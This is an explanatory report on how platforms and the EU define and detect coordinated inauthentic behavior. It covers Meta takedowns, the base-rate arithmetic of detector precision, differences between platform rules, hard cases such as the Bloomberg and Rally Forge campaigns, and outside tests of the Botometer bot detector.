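# Error Rates and Value Choices in Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior

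## What coordinated inauthentic behavior is and how detectors look for it

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is when social media accounts work together while hiding who really runs them. Platforms search for groups of such accounts and remove them, often many at once, in what the industry calls a takedown. In one 2026 takedown, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. The operators ran political meme accounts with about 79,400 followers in total, posted about immigration and the Israel-Palestine conflict, and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them. They connected only through proxy or hosting servers in the United States and Canada, which replaced the operators' internet addresses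 with their own. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the operators had links to Iran.

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in July 2018, after the disclosure that Russia's Internet Research Agency had used the platform to interfere in the 2016 US election (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024, *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*). The term "influence operation" is broader and covers any organised, usually covert effort by a state, party or firm to sway public debate. These operations often use fake accounts, but a government can also pay real people to post under their own names.

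The claim that the 35 accounts were fake and worked together is separate from the claim that people in Iran ran them. Researchers call the claim about who ran a network its attribution, and the evidence for it can be much weaker. In October 2018 Facebook removed 82 Pages, Groups and accounts whose owners mostly posed as US citizens. Gleicher (2018) reported for the company in *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* that a manual review had linked them to Iran, but that Facebook had found no ties to the Iranian government and could not say for sure who was responsible. So a takedown can be right while its attribution is wrong or missing. The error rates discussed below concern only whether the accounts were genuine.

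### Automation, coordination, deception and falsehood

"Bots", "troll networks" and "disinformation" involve at least four properties, each of which can occur without the others, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

Automation is the simplest sign that detectors look for. A bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) note in *Botometer 101*, a guide to a public bot detector, that many social bots are benign. For example, an account that posts earthquake alerts by script is a bot but doesn't deceive anyone.

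People can coordinate without software or fake names. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which inflated the expected attendance and left many seats empty. Mannocci and colleagues report that Facebook's head of security called this tactical and sophisticated but would not have acted on it as CIB, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. The teenagers did mislead the campaign, but the deception that matters for CIB is mostly about who is speaking.

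Coordinated inauthentic behavior can also involve true content. One network that Meta attributed to ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, promoted authentic Reuters and Politico articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev while running surveys on whether Americans viewed him positively. A fact-checker who looked only at those articles would have had no reason to object. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse example of a conspiracy theorist who promotes pseudo-science under his own name, where the content is distorted but unlikely to be part of a covert campaign. Its framework has separate criteria for whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether they hide it.

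Real operations often combine coordination, automation and fake accounts. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts from a commercial operation in Israel, which had clusters of automated fake accounts that used AI to write relevant comments under the network's own posts to make them look popular. But these properties do not reliably occur together. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) compared how coordinated different Twitter communities were with how automated their accounts looked, and found almost no correlation. Errors in the bot detector that produced the automation scores may partly explain this result.

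*It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from Iran. Five coders read the profiles and posts of 1,388 pro-government accounts that were active during the 2022 protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. They judged about 84% of the accounts probably not coordinated and found few that were automated or fake. The accounts' main tactic was abuse. The sample covers only tweets that drew more than 1,000 likes in a day, which favours prominent real people and would miss small accounts that only retweeted them. The coders also had no access to login data. The study does establish that many of the attacks on the movement came from real people posting under their own names, whom a rule against fake accounts does not cover.

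Scholars disagree about where deception begins. Mannocci and colleagues classify Arab Spring protesters who concealed their identities as inauthentic but harmless. Malkamäki and colleagues hold that hiding an identity is covert misrepresentation only if the person pretends to be someone they are not. A detector that flags an anonymous dissident is therefore correct under the first view, though someone must then decide to leave the account alone, and mistaken under the second. Researchers have to choose between these definitions before they can count a detector's errors.

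### Where a flag comes from

Suspicion can start from one account's own traits, from the likeness between accounts, or from technical records that only the platform holds.

A bot detector assesses one account at a time. Researchers collect accounts already labelled as human or bot, convert each into a long list of numerical features (account age, posting rhythm, who follows whom, word use), and train a classifier to distinguish the two groups. Botometer, the tool that Yang and colleagues describe, uses over 1,000 features. Its score is the share of many small rules that classify the account as a bot. An account scoring 0.7 looks more like the bots in the training data than one scoring 0.3, but the score does not mean it has a 70% chance of being a bot. The labels are also less reliable than they look, because there is no agreed operational definition of a social bot and experienced researchers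 have difficulty classifying ambiguous accounts.

Detectors that score accounts one at a time can miss coordination. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes a botnet of 1,140 accounts that posted cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content written with ChatGPT. Each account may look normal on its own, but the accounts post and interact in highly similar ways.

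A coordination detector looks for accounts that act alike. It starts from a log of actions, each with a type (a post, a share), a target, some content and a time. It then measures how similar any two accounts are, for instance by how often they share the same link within minutes of each other, and links the pairs that are more similar than independent users would be by chance. It outputs clusters of linked accounts. Mannocci and colleagues call this step detection and separate it from characterisation, which is finding out who the actors are and what they want. Identity and intent have to be inferred, whereas actions are visible and hard to fake.

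In practice, there is a large gap between detecting coordination and establishing that it is inauthentic. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined several indicators to find 11 clusters in posts about the war. Some looked like open organising by identifiable groups. Others looked more like inauthentic networks, with copy-pasted templates, almost no original posts and heavy sharing of a few targets, and one presented itself as a fact-checker while mixing valid debunks with false claims. The study reports that its coordination signals cannot definitively separate the two. A union or fan club that asks its members to share a post at noon will produce much the same pattern as a hired network.

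Technical records that outsiders do not have can help here. A platform can see the internet (IP) addresses, devices and logins behind each account, and sometimes the payments. If 30 supposed strangers in 30 cities log in from one phone, that is strong evidence of coordination, whatever they post. Operators know this, and Meta describes an Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan whose operators kept separate people and devices for each of their fake media brands and held accounts in reserve. The 35 fake Americans' IP addresses pointed to North America. Meta still found links to Iran, but its summary does not describe them, so readers have to take that finding on trust.

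Leads may also come from outside the company. Meta found one Russian network, built around an invented think tank, after reviewing information from OpenAI. Governments also send leads. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta removes thousands of accounts flagged by Taiwan in China influence probe* covers one such case from November 2026.

Software does nearly all the work of detecting ordinary fake accounts, which are too numerous to review by hand. In a report on the second half of 2025, Meta reported acting against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same six months, it removed one CIB network that targeted the European Economic Area, though the comparison is loose because the first figures are worldwide. Detecting covert networks takes both software and human investigators. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes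 expert investigations as the means of finding novel behaviour, and large-scale detection as the means of keeping known bad actors off.

An Iranian case in Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* shows how automated systems and investigators divide the work. Automated systems detected the operation early, when it had 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts. Investigators then used shared infrastructure and behaviour to link the accounts, and traced them to individuals in Iran despite the operators' use of clean devices and proxy servers. After the takedown, the operators returned with hastily made accounts that did little except comment. Software removed some of these and staff removed the rest. Automated removal can also come before a takedown. When Facebook announced the removal of a domestic network in Spain, Gleicher (2019) noted in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic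 Behavior in Spain* that automated systems had already disabled many of its fake accounts.

### Counting the errors

A detector may give every account on a platform a score and flag those above a threshold. Recall (R) is the share of covert accounts that it flags. The false positive rate (F) is the share of genuine accounts that it flags. The base rate (π) is the share of all accounts that are covert. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are covert, matters most to people whose accounts have been removed.

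The other three determine precision. Out of all accounts, a fraction πR are covert and flagged, while a fraction (1−π)F are genuine and flagged anyway. So:

precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)F)

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 accounts belong to covert operators, a detector with R = 0.9 and F = 0.01 flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 genuine accounts, or 9,990. Its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve flagged accounts are genuine.

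The problem comes almost entirely from the base rate. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with deepfake fraud, a defence with the same recall and false positive rate reaches 47.6% precision when 1% of cases are attacks. When 0.1% are attacks, as in the example above, the false positive rate must fall tenfold to bring precision back to 47.4%. Many published accuracy figures hide this effect. Developers often report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen covert account scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), citing earlier work on classifiers, notes that such measures do not change with the base rate, whereas precision does. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUC even when most of its flags are wrong.

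The base rate can change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. When 1% of the images are AI-generated, a single detector has a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several has a precision of 13%, because the ensemble raises false alarms about nine times as often.

Even specialists can confuse precision with the false positive rate. Yang and colleagues describe a cut-off above which 10% of accounts are human, and call this a false positive rate of 10%. In this report's terms, it is a precision of 90%, and the false positive rate could be far lower. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives figures for posts rather than networks that show how far the two measures can differ. About one in ten removals was a mistake, but the mistakes came to less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content produced. Both figures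 are based on the same errors, so a company or its critics can cite whichever supports their case.

The formula also helps explain why platforms can automate the removal of ordinary fakes but tend to assign human investigators to covert networks. Meta estimates that fake accounts of all kinds made up 4 to 5% of Facebook's daily users in late 2025. At 5%, the detector in the example would have a precision of about 83%. The base rate for covert networks is presumably far lower, which makes a second check worthwhile. If investigators review all 10,890 flagged accounts, and they too catch 90% of the covert ones and wrongly condemn 1% of the genuine ones, they will confirm 810 covert accounts and condemn about 100 genuine ones. Precision rises to 89%, but recall drops to 81% and the team has to do 10,890 reviews. This calculation assumes that the investigators' mistakes are independent of the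 software's. If both rely on the same clue, such as a shared proxy service that thousands of ordinary people also use, the second check helps much less.

The remaining option is to adjust the threshold for flagging an account. Raising it reduces both wrongful and correct flags, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) explains for surveillance systems. An extremely high threshold gives near-perfect precision only because the system flags almost nobody. The table uses invented but plausible rates for the same million accounts.

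| Threshold | R | F | Operators missed | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 0.05 | 20 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.01 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 0.60 | 0.001 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Very high | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 700 | 100 | 75% |

Moving from the middle row to the high row spares about 9,000 genuine accounts but misses 300 more operators, or 30 genuine accounts spared per extra operator missed. That trade is worthwhile if missing one covert account is less than 30 times as bad as wrongly removing one genuine account. Moving from the high row to the very high row spares only about three genuine accounts per extra operator missed. Statistics can't determine how many wrongful removals are as bad as one missed operator. That depends on what the operators would have achieved (some networks have tens of thousands of followers and others a few hundred),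 what wrongly removed users lose and whether they can get it back, and who is weighing the harms.

The choice of threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues that more false alarms can be justified when a flag prompts a callback before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Similarly, a platform could reasonably use the middle threshold to choose which accounts its investigators review. If it deleted every flagged account instead, it would remove 9,990 genuine users along with 900 operators.

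## How platforms' rules define manipulation

Platforms' written rules differ on which accounts they treat as manipulative. X can suspend real people for paid reposting that Meta does not treat as CIB, so flagging the same behavior can be correct on X and wrong on Meta. The rules draw on five possible elements: a fake identity, coordination or common control, an intention, a foreign origin, and harm. Meta's wording has the longest public history, and Meta has added and removed several of these elements over time.

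### Meta's rule since 2018

Facebook (now Meta) used the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (CIB) loosely at first. In December 2018, Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, posted a video explaining the term and a list of that year's relevant announcements. The list included the removal of 559 Pages and 251 accounts for spam as well as CIB, and a ban on 20 individuals and organisations in Myanmar, among them military officials, who were real people. A month later, in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*, Gleicher (2019) described CIB as setting up groups of accounts that deceived people about their operators' identity and activities. He added that Facebook was removing the networks for their behaviour, not for what they posted.

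In October 2019 Facebook added a separate section on inauthentic behavior to its Community Standards, the company's rulebook. The change log in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* preserves the text. The broad offence, "inauthentic behavior", meant using accounts, Pages, Groups or events to mislead people about who someone was, how popular something was, what an audience was for or where content came from, or to evade enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) was the narrower offence of using several of these assets together, with fake accounts central to the operation. CIB on behalf of a foreign or government actor was also called "Foreign or Government Interference".

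Facebook's penalties depended on who was behind a campaign. Gleicher explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that Facebook would remove the accounts directly involved in a domestic, non-government campaign, including real ones. If a foreign actor or any government was behind the campaign, Facebook would remove everything connected to the operation or to the people and organisations that ran it, and would announce the removal immediately. He considered governments that target their own citizens especially worrying because they can combine deception with state power.

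In the same post, Gleicher wrote that Facebook does not act on the basis of who the actors are. The two positions are compatible if the actors' identity affects only the penalty, not the finding that they broke the rule. But the harshest penalty then depends on attribution, which Facebook could not always establish, as in the 2018 Iranian case.

*Hoodwinked 2* (2020), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, called Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) "still somewhat cloaked in mystery". Part of the difficulty was that fakery alone did not show which rule a network had broken. Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* described operators who used American political issues to lure people to websites filled with ads or merchandise. Their networks can look like political influence operations, but the operators want clicks. Facebook treated them as ordinary inauthentic behavior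 and reserved CIB for attempts to manipulate public debate. By the time of Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), the definition of CIB included "a strategic goal", so investigators had to establish a motive as well as identify fake accounts.

A later version of Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) made the motive explicit by requiring that operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". They also had to use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic, and a variety of techniques to achieve strategic objectives. Meta has since deleted the conditions on motive and variety of techniques. The current rule defines CIB as a particularly sophisticated form of inauthentic behavior in which false identities are central and operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has also dropped Government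 Interference as a separate category and removed deception about popularity from the section. The previous version applied "agnostic of content, political or otherwise", while the current one applies "agnostic of content or ideology".

These cuts make the rule easier to apply. Investigators can often show false identities and evasion from login records, but they have to read the posts and guess at the purpose to show that someone mainly wants to sway a debate. The shorter definition is also broader. On its face it covers a sophisticated network of fake shops as well as a troll farm, so readers can no longer infer from the label that politics was involved. A government that runs fake accounts against its own citizens still breaks the rule, but Meta no longer singles this out. Operators in a different country from their audience still have a separate category, Foreign Interference.

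The same section of Meta's rules contains a prohibition that depends on both content and speaker. Governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media may not use their official departments or embassies to deny the use of force during an attack on another state's territory in violation of the UN Charter. This fits Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though Meta names no country. An embassy that posts such a denial under its own name deceives nobody about who is speaking, so the reasons Meta gives for the rest of the section don't explain this prohibition, though it may have other good reasons for it.

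### When the people are real

After the attack on the US Congress on 6 January 2021, an internal Facebook report examined the Stop the Steal campaign, which had disputed Donald Trump's election defeat. According to *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), the leaked report concluded that the company's focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people.

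In September 2021 Facebook announced a rule against "coordinated social harm". *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) defined this as the work of networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break the platform's rules systematically and cause harm on or off it. Gleicher argued that a tightly organised group can do far more damage than its individual posts suggest. Facebook could therefore act against the core of the network as a whole, by disabling accounts or showing its posts to fewer people.

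Facebook first applied its rule against coordinated social harm to people associated with Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a German movement against Covid-19 restrictions. They had used their own and duplicate accounts to promote the claim that the restrictions were part of a plan to strip citizens of their rights. Facebook said they had repeatedly broken its rules on health misinformation, incitement and hate speech, and cited public reports of violence against journalists, police and medical staff. It removed fewer than 150 accounts and pages, as Nation Thailand reported in *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021), and blocked the network's web domains, but did not ban all Querdenken content.

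To apply this rule, Facebook had to show prior violations, organisation and harm, but not deception about identity. Because the prior violations were mostly about content, misjudging whether a post was health misinformation could lead Facebook to misjudge a whole network, which cannot happen in the same way under a rule about fake accounts. Facebook saw the risk to legitimate movements. Its threat disruption director, David Agranovich, told reporters that the company had to distinguish adversarial networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change", SpaceDaily reported. Making that distinction requires judging a group's cause as well as its conduct.

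Meta (2021) then added two narrower rules. One covers "brigading", defined as people working together to mass comment, mass post or use other repetitive behaviour to harass or silence others. Under this rule, Meta removed a network in Italy and France that targeted medical professionals. The other covers mass reporting. Both rules come closer than the Querdenken rule to judging behaviour alone, because investigators can identify mass commenting on a doctor's page without deciding whether vaccines work.

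### X, TikTok and YouTube

X has the broadest rule, because it covers tactics that real people use under their own names. X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be genuine and transparent about their source, identity and popularity. It bans "fake personas" that deceive or disrupt, and one person running several accounts that boost the same content. It also bans coordinated exchanges of likes or reposts, paying others to inflate engagement, repeatedly posting identical text, and using trending hashtags "with an intent to subvert or manipulate a conversation". The bans apply even without a foreign operator, a political aim or any harm beyond disruption of the platform. X says in its *California Terms of Service Report* that the policy merged older ones without changing their language.

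X allows people to coordinate in expressing support for or opposition to a cause, as long as they do it authentically and "in a non-violative manner". This gives organisers little guidance, since it permits only coordination that does not break the rules. A union that asks members to post the same message would need to know whether the protection for authentic coordination or the ban on repeated identical posts takes priority.

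TikTok calls this kind of manipulation "covert influence operations". Its 2023 guidelines prohibited attempts to sway public opinion while misleading users or the platform about an account's identity, origin, operating location, popularity or purpose (*Integrity and Authenticity*, 2023). *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (Pegum, 2024), published during Romania's presidential election, lists three things that the company's investigators look for: accounts that coordinate, accounts that mislead users or TikTok's systems, and an attempt to manipulate public debate. Evidence of coordination can be as strong as shared devices or as weak as working together to spread the same narrative. Any political campaign meets the weaker standard, so investigators mostly have to rely on the second test to tell prohibited operations from ordinary campaigns. Pegum says that people who authentically campaign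 together for a cause or express a shared political opinion don't break the rule.

The guidelines in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) prohibit more than false identity. Accounts may not engage in "coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue", or post for a foreign government or military without disclosing it. Someone using their real name can break either rule by not disclosing an arrangement. While TikTok reviews accounts suspected of undisclosed foreign posting, it may make their content harder to find, so some users are penalized before anyone has decided whether they broke the rules. A new version of the guidelines took effect in September 2026, and Conduct Atlas, an automated tracker of policy changes, noted changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

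YouTube publishes less about how it defines manipulation. Its *Spam Policy* covers "coordinated networks of channels" but deals with fake engagement, scams, scraped videos and mass-produced content. It doesn't define an influence operation, yet YouTube removes thousands of channels under that label. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) describes each removal in about two sentences, giving the number of channels, usually the country, the language, and whom the content supported or criticised. In April, for example, Google closed 992 channels linked to India that supported an Indian political party. In May it closed 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticised another.

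Many of these campaigns appear to be domestic, and supporting a party is legal and ordinary. Google presumably removed them for some kind of deception, but it does not describe the deception. Readers therefore learn only about the campaigns' politics, which are supposed to be irrelevant, and not about their behaviour.

### The European Union's term

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), uses a different concept. In *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), it proposed that term, usually shortened to FIMI, for a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and can come from states, non-state actors or their proxies. The EEAS cannot remove accounts, but governments and researchers use its definition to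 decide what counts as an attack.

Unlike Meta's definition of manipulation, the EEAS's does not require fake accounts. Manipulation can be fake websites, forged letters, harassment, the censorship of critical voices, or the spread of false information, and coordination can include officials and state media working together openly. The EEAS calls proving intent one of the key challenges, and it infers intent when an actor combines several tactics and uses them repeatedly. This method is workable, but professional public relations teams also combine and repeat tactics, so the inference depends on having already classed the tactics as manipulative.

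Foreign origin is also hard to establish. EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, leaving 65% unattributed. The EEAS says that both states rely on covert networks, which make attribution harder. It also states in *The threat landscape* that it focuses in particular on Russia and China, in line with its external mandate, so its count cannot show how much manipulation comes from other countries or from inside the EU. The EUISS, an EU research institute, has argued for moving past the division between foreign and domestic, and for studying activities that may not be explicitly intentional or coordinated. That approach would suit analysts who want to understand how narratives spread, but it would leave little ground for sanctions or takedowns besides the judgement that the narratives are harmful.

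The table sets out what each rule requires.

| Rule | Fake identity | Coordination or common control | Intent | Foreign origin | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, CIB (current) | Yes | Yes, a network under common control | To deceive or evade enforcement | Only for the Foreign Interference label | No |
| Facebook, coordinated social harm (2021) | No | Yes, a tightly organised group | To break the rules systematically | No | Yes |
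| X, authenticity | For some violations | For some violations | For some violations | No | No |
| TikTok, covert influence operations | No, secrecy can be enough | Usually | To influence public discussion | Only for undisclosed posting on behalf of foreign entities | No |
| YouTube, spam | No | No | For some violations | No | No |
| EU, FIMI | No | Yes | Yes, inferred from repeated tactics | Yes | Potential harm is enough |

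### Four hard cases

In early 2020 Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination hired hundreds of people in California, at $2,500 a month, to promote him to their friends and followers. The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Twitter had suspended 70 accounts for platform manipulation after they posted identical pro-Bloomberg messages. Facebook did not treat the organisers as a CIB network because they were real people using their own accounts, and its definition depended on fake ones.

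X still prohibits paying others to inflate engagement, so it could make the same decision today. Meta's current rule, which refers to false identities under common control, supports the opposite decision even more clearly. On TikTok the organisers would break the rule if they hid the arrangement. Disclosing it might not be enough, because TikTok also bans paid political advertising, disclosed or not. The EU's term would not apply to an American campaign addressing Americans.

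Later that year a marketing firm, Rally Forge, paid teenagers in Arizona to comment on political posts on behalf of clients that included Turning Point USA, a conservative group. Facebook, quoted in CJR, described them as recruits who would "pose as unaffiliated voters". Facebook removed the network in October 2020 and banned the firm after finding fake accounts, some under slight variations of the operators' own names.

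Payment, central direction and political purpose were present in both cases, but Facebook treated them differently because of the accounts used. If every teenager had posted from a long-standing personal account without mentioning the money, readers would have been misled about almost the same thing, whether the opinions were spontaneous. CIB would not have covered this, though TikTok's ban on secret coordination would have. Facebook's line is defensible because it is easier to check whether an account is fake than whether a sincere supporter is also being paid. However, it lets campaigns avoid the rule by paying people to post from their own accounts.

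Fan communities don't pay their members to post and usually have no hidden sponsor. In June 2020, fans of Korean pop music flooded the hashtag #WhiteLivesMatter with videos of their favourite groups to drown out the people using it. This looks like a plain violation of X's rule against using a popular hashtag to subvert a conversation, but it also looks like coordinating to express opposition, which X allows. Fans who each use one account would not meet Meta's definition, and TikTok would have trouble calling a public appeal secret. Many of the fans lived outside the United States and acted deliberately and together on an American controversy. Under the EU's definition, the result depends on whether they threatened democratic values or defended them, a political judgement that cannot be made from login records.

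Mistakes can do the most harm to pseudonymous dissidents. X does not require real names, but it prohibits misleading profile information "for the purpose of deceiving others", and an activist with a stock photo and a false home town does intend to deceive the police. Several activists who shared a set of false-name accounts, used proxy servers and kept spare devices would meet Meta's definition of CIB almost word for word, because a security trainer would advise the same methods that Meta calls adversarial. If they lived in exile and wrote for readers at home, they would also meet the definition of Foreign Interference, which depends on where the operators are located. TikTok's investigators count concealing one's location as a sign of misleading behaviour.

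Presumably Meta's investigators would leave such a group alone if they recognised it, but the policy gives them no grounds for doing so because Meta has deleted the references to purpose that might have provided them. Even under the older test of whether operators mainly sought to manipulate public debate, someone would have had to decide that a dissident's campaign is persuasion and a government's is manipulation. The EU's reference to democratic values handles the case better in principle, but it makes the judgement openly political.

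### The argument for judging behavior

In the October 2019 post, Gleicher argued for looking at behaviour because most of what covert campaigns publish isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic accounts. A rule about content would therefore miss most campaigns, and it would also punish uninvolved people by removing their posts. Facebook's investigators had seen operators reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and had seen real people share memes without knowing that an influence operation had made them, as CJR reported.

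*Actors, Behaviors, Content*, a 2019 paper by the influence operations researcher Camille François, put the distinction into a framework. A campaign may be objectionable because manipulative actors run it, because it uses deceptive behaviour, or because its content is harmful. Each calls for a different kind of evidence. Any user can read a post and form an opinion of it, but few outsiders can see who runs an account or how a hundred accounts act together. This helps explain why public debate keeps returning to content, while platforms, which hold the login data, prefer to talk about behaviour. It also means that the public has to trust the platforms on the most important evidence.

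A platform that judges behaviour rather than content does not have to decide whether a claim about immigration or a war is true, and it can apply one standard to both sides of a dispute. This is a considerable advantage for a company operating in countries whose governments want to decide for themselves which claims are true.

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies content moderation, objected in a 2020 Slate essay that "coordinated" and "inauthentic" have no fixed meaning. Coordination and authenticity are matters of degree, and a platform that treats them as simple facts can draw the line where it likes. Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, wrote in Wired, as quoted by CJR, that "enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts is actually a routine campaign practice". Campaigns write messages for volunteers and tell them when to post, without asking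 them to disclose this in every post. Research usage is no stricter. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) applies the term to synchronised accounts that are often automated or inauthentic, so it can also cover accounts that are neither.

Facebook replied that fake accounts provide a fixed criterion. Its definition of CIB required them, and it accepted that many deceptive efforts did not meet that definition. This answers McGregor's objection well, since volunteers who post under their own names fall outside the definition however closely a campaign directs them. It only partly answers Douek's. Whether an account is fake is often a matter of fact, but it is still a matter of degree whether fake accounts are "central" to a movement that also has thousands of real members, or whether its methods are "particularly sophisticated". Requiring fake accounts also left a gap, which Stop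 the Steal exposed, and the rule that Facebook wrote to close it made content a factor again.

Another weakness of the behaviour rule is that it does not cover which networks investigators look for or which leads from governments they take up first. Meta promises not to remove a network for its ideology, but a company could apply the rule correctly in every case and still remove a disproportionate number of networks from one side if it searched that side harder. Investigators also have to read the posts, because to tell an influence operation from a clickbait business they must see what the accounts talk about and judge what the operators hoped to gain.

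## Tests of bot detectors on accounts of known type

Researchers can measure a detector's errors only on accounts whose type they already know, such as bots that announce themselves or members of a national parliament. Most outside tests of this kind have examined Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts one at a time. Botometer stopped scoring live accounts in 2023, so its error rates describe only past performance, and they cover the detection of automation, not deception. The causes of the errors still matter because newer detectors are trained on many of the same labelled accounts.

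### How Botometer worked

Botometer took its features from an account's 200 most recent tweets and from tweets that mentioned it. Its score, from 0 to 1, reflected how closely the account resembled the bots in its training data. Researchers had labelled some of those bots by hand, bought others from sellers of fake followers, and taken others from lists of self-declared bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, trace the largest group of "bots" in the 2019 training data to spammy accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected those accounts had called them "content polluters" and never claimed that software ran them.

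Because the score is not a probability, the makers added a second number, the "complete automation probability" (CAP). Since version 4, announced in Indiana University's *Botometer V4* (2020), the CAP has been the estimated chance that an account with a given score or higher is automated. If the makers are right about how common bots are, this is the precision a user would get by flagging every account at or above that score. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the CAP assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, an estimate that came from an earlier version of Botometer and had not been verified by hand.

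Social scientists mostly wanted to count bots, which required a threshold. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) found that studies had chosen quite different ones. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 and concluded that automated accounts posted two-thirds of the tweets linking to popular websites. Keller and Klinger, who studied the 2017 German election, used 0.76 and counted 9.9% of the parties' followers as bots. Zhang and colleagues used a CAP of 0.25. These researchers had not agreed on how many missed bots to accept to avoid wrongly flagging a person.

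The choice of threshold can reverse a finding. Yang and colleagues collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but with a threshold of 0.7 the reverse was true. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts scoring around 0.6, whereas more of the Apple tweets came from accounts scoring near 1.

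Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting bots this way is circular. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account with features x a bot when

π · p(x | bot) > (1 − π) · p(x | human)

where π is the share of bots in the population. Lowering the threshold amounts to assuming a larger π, but π is what the researcher set out to measure. Someone who expects many bots will pick a low threshold and find many.

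### Three months of daily scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that a person could easily classify. The human accounts belonged to 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 mostly English-language accounts, many of them from Botwiki, a directory of creative Twitter bots, and 27 German-language ones. They added 2,161 accounts labelled by Botometer's makers, for a total of 4,134. A script requested a score for each account every day from March to June 2019.

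The AUC, the chance that a random bot scores higher than a random human, was 0.85 for the whole collection, compared with the 0.94 that the makers reported on their own data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts to get a set of 100,000 with 15% bots, the share the makers estimated for Twitter. The table gives results for two cut-offs from published studies. Precision and recall come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from them.

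| Accounts and cut-off | Precision | Recall | Bots flagged, of 15,000 | Humans flagged, of 85,000 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, score 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 3,000 | about 2,100 | 2.5% |
| German politicians and bots, score 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1,500 | about 4,750 | 5.6% |
| All, CAP 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 4,350 | about 3,600 | 4.2% |
| German politicians and bots, CAP 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 2,700 | about 6,300 | 7.4% |

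In the first row, Botometer finds 20% of the 15,000 bots, or 3,000. If these are 59% of the flagged accounts, the other 41% are people, about 2,100 of them. The share is this high even though the tool wrongly flags only 2.5% of the humans. In the test with German politicians, three in four flagged accounts are people. This is the base-rate effect again, and the tool's low recall makes it worse.

The 15% may also be too high. Twitter told investors in 2021 that bots made up less than 5% of its monetizable users, a figure Elon Musk disputed before he bought the company. At 5%, with the same error rates, precision would fall to about 30% for the whole collection and 9% for the German politicians.

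Botometer separated the same set of bots from US legislators much better than from German ones (AUC 0.93 against 0.77), so the difference must come from the politicians' accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser attribute it mainly to language, but that may not be the whole reason, because the score they used leaves out the features that assume English text. An English-specific score did worse than this one at separating German politicians from German bots (0.68 against 0.76), though with only 27 bots the margins of error overlap.

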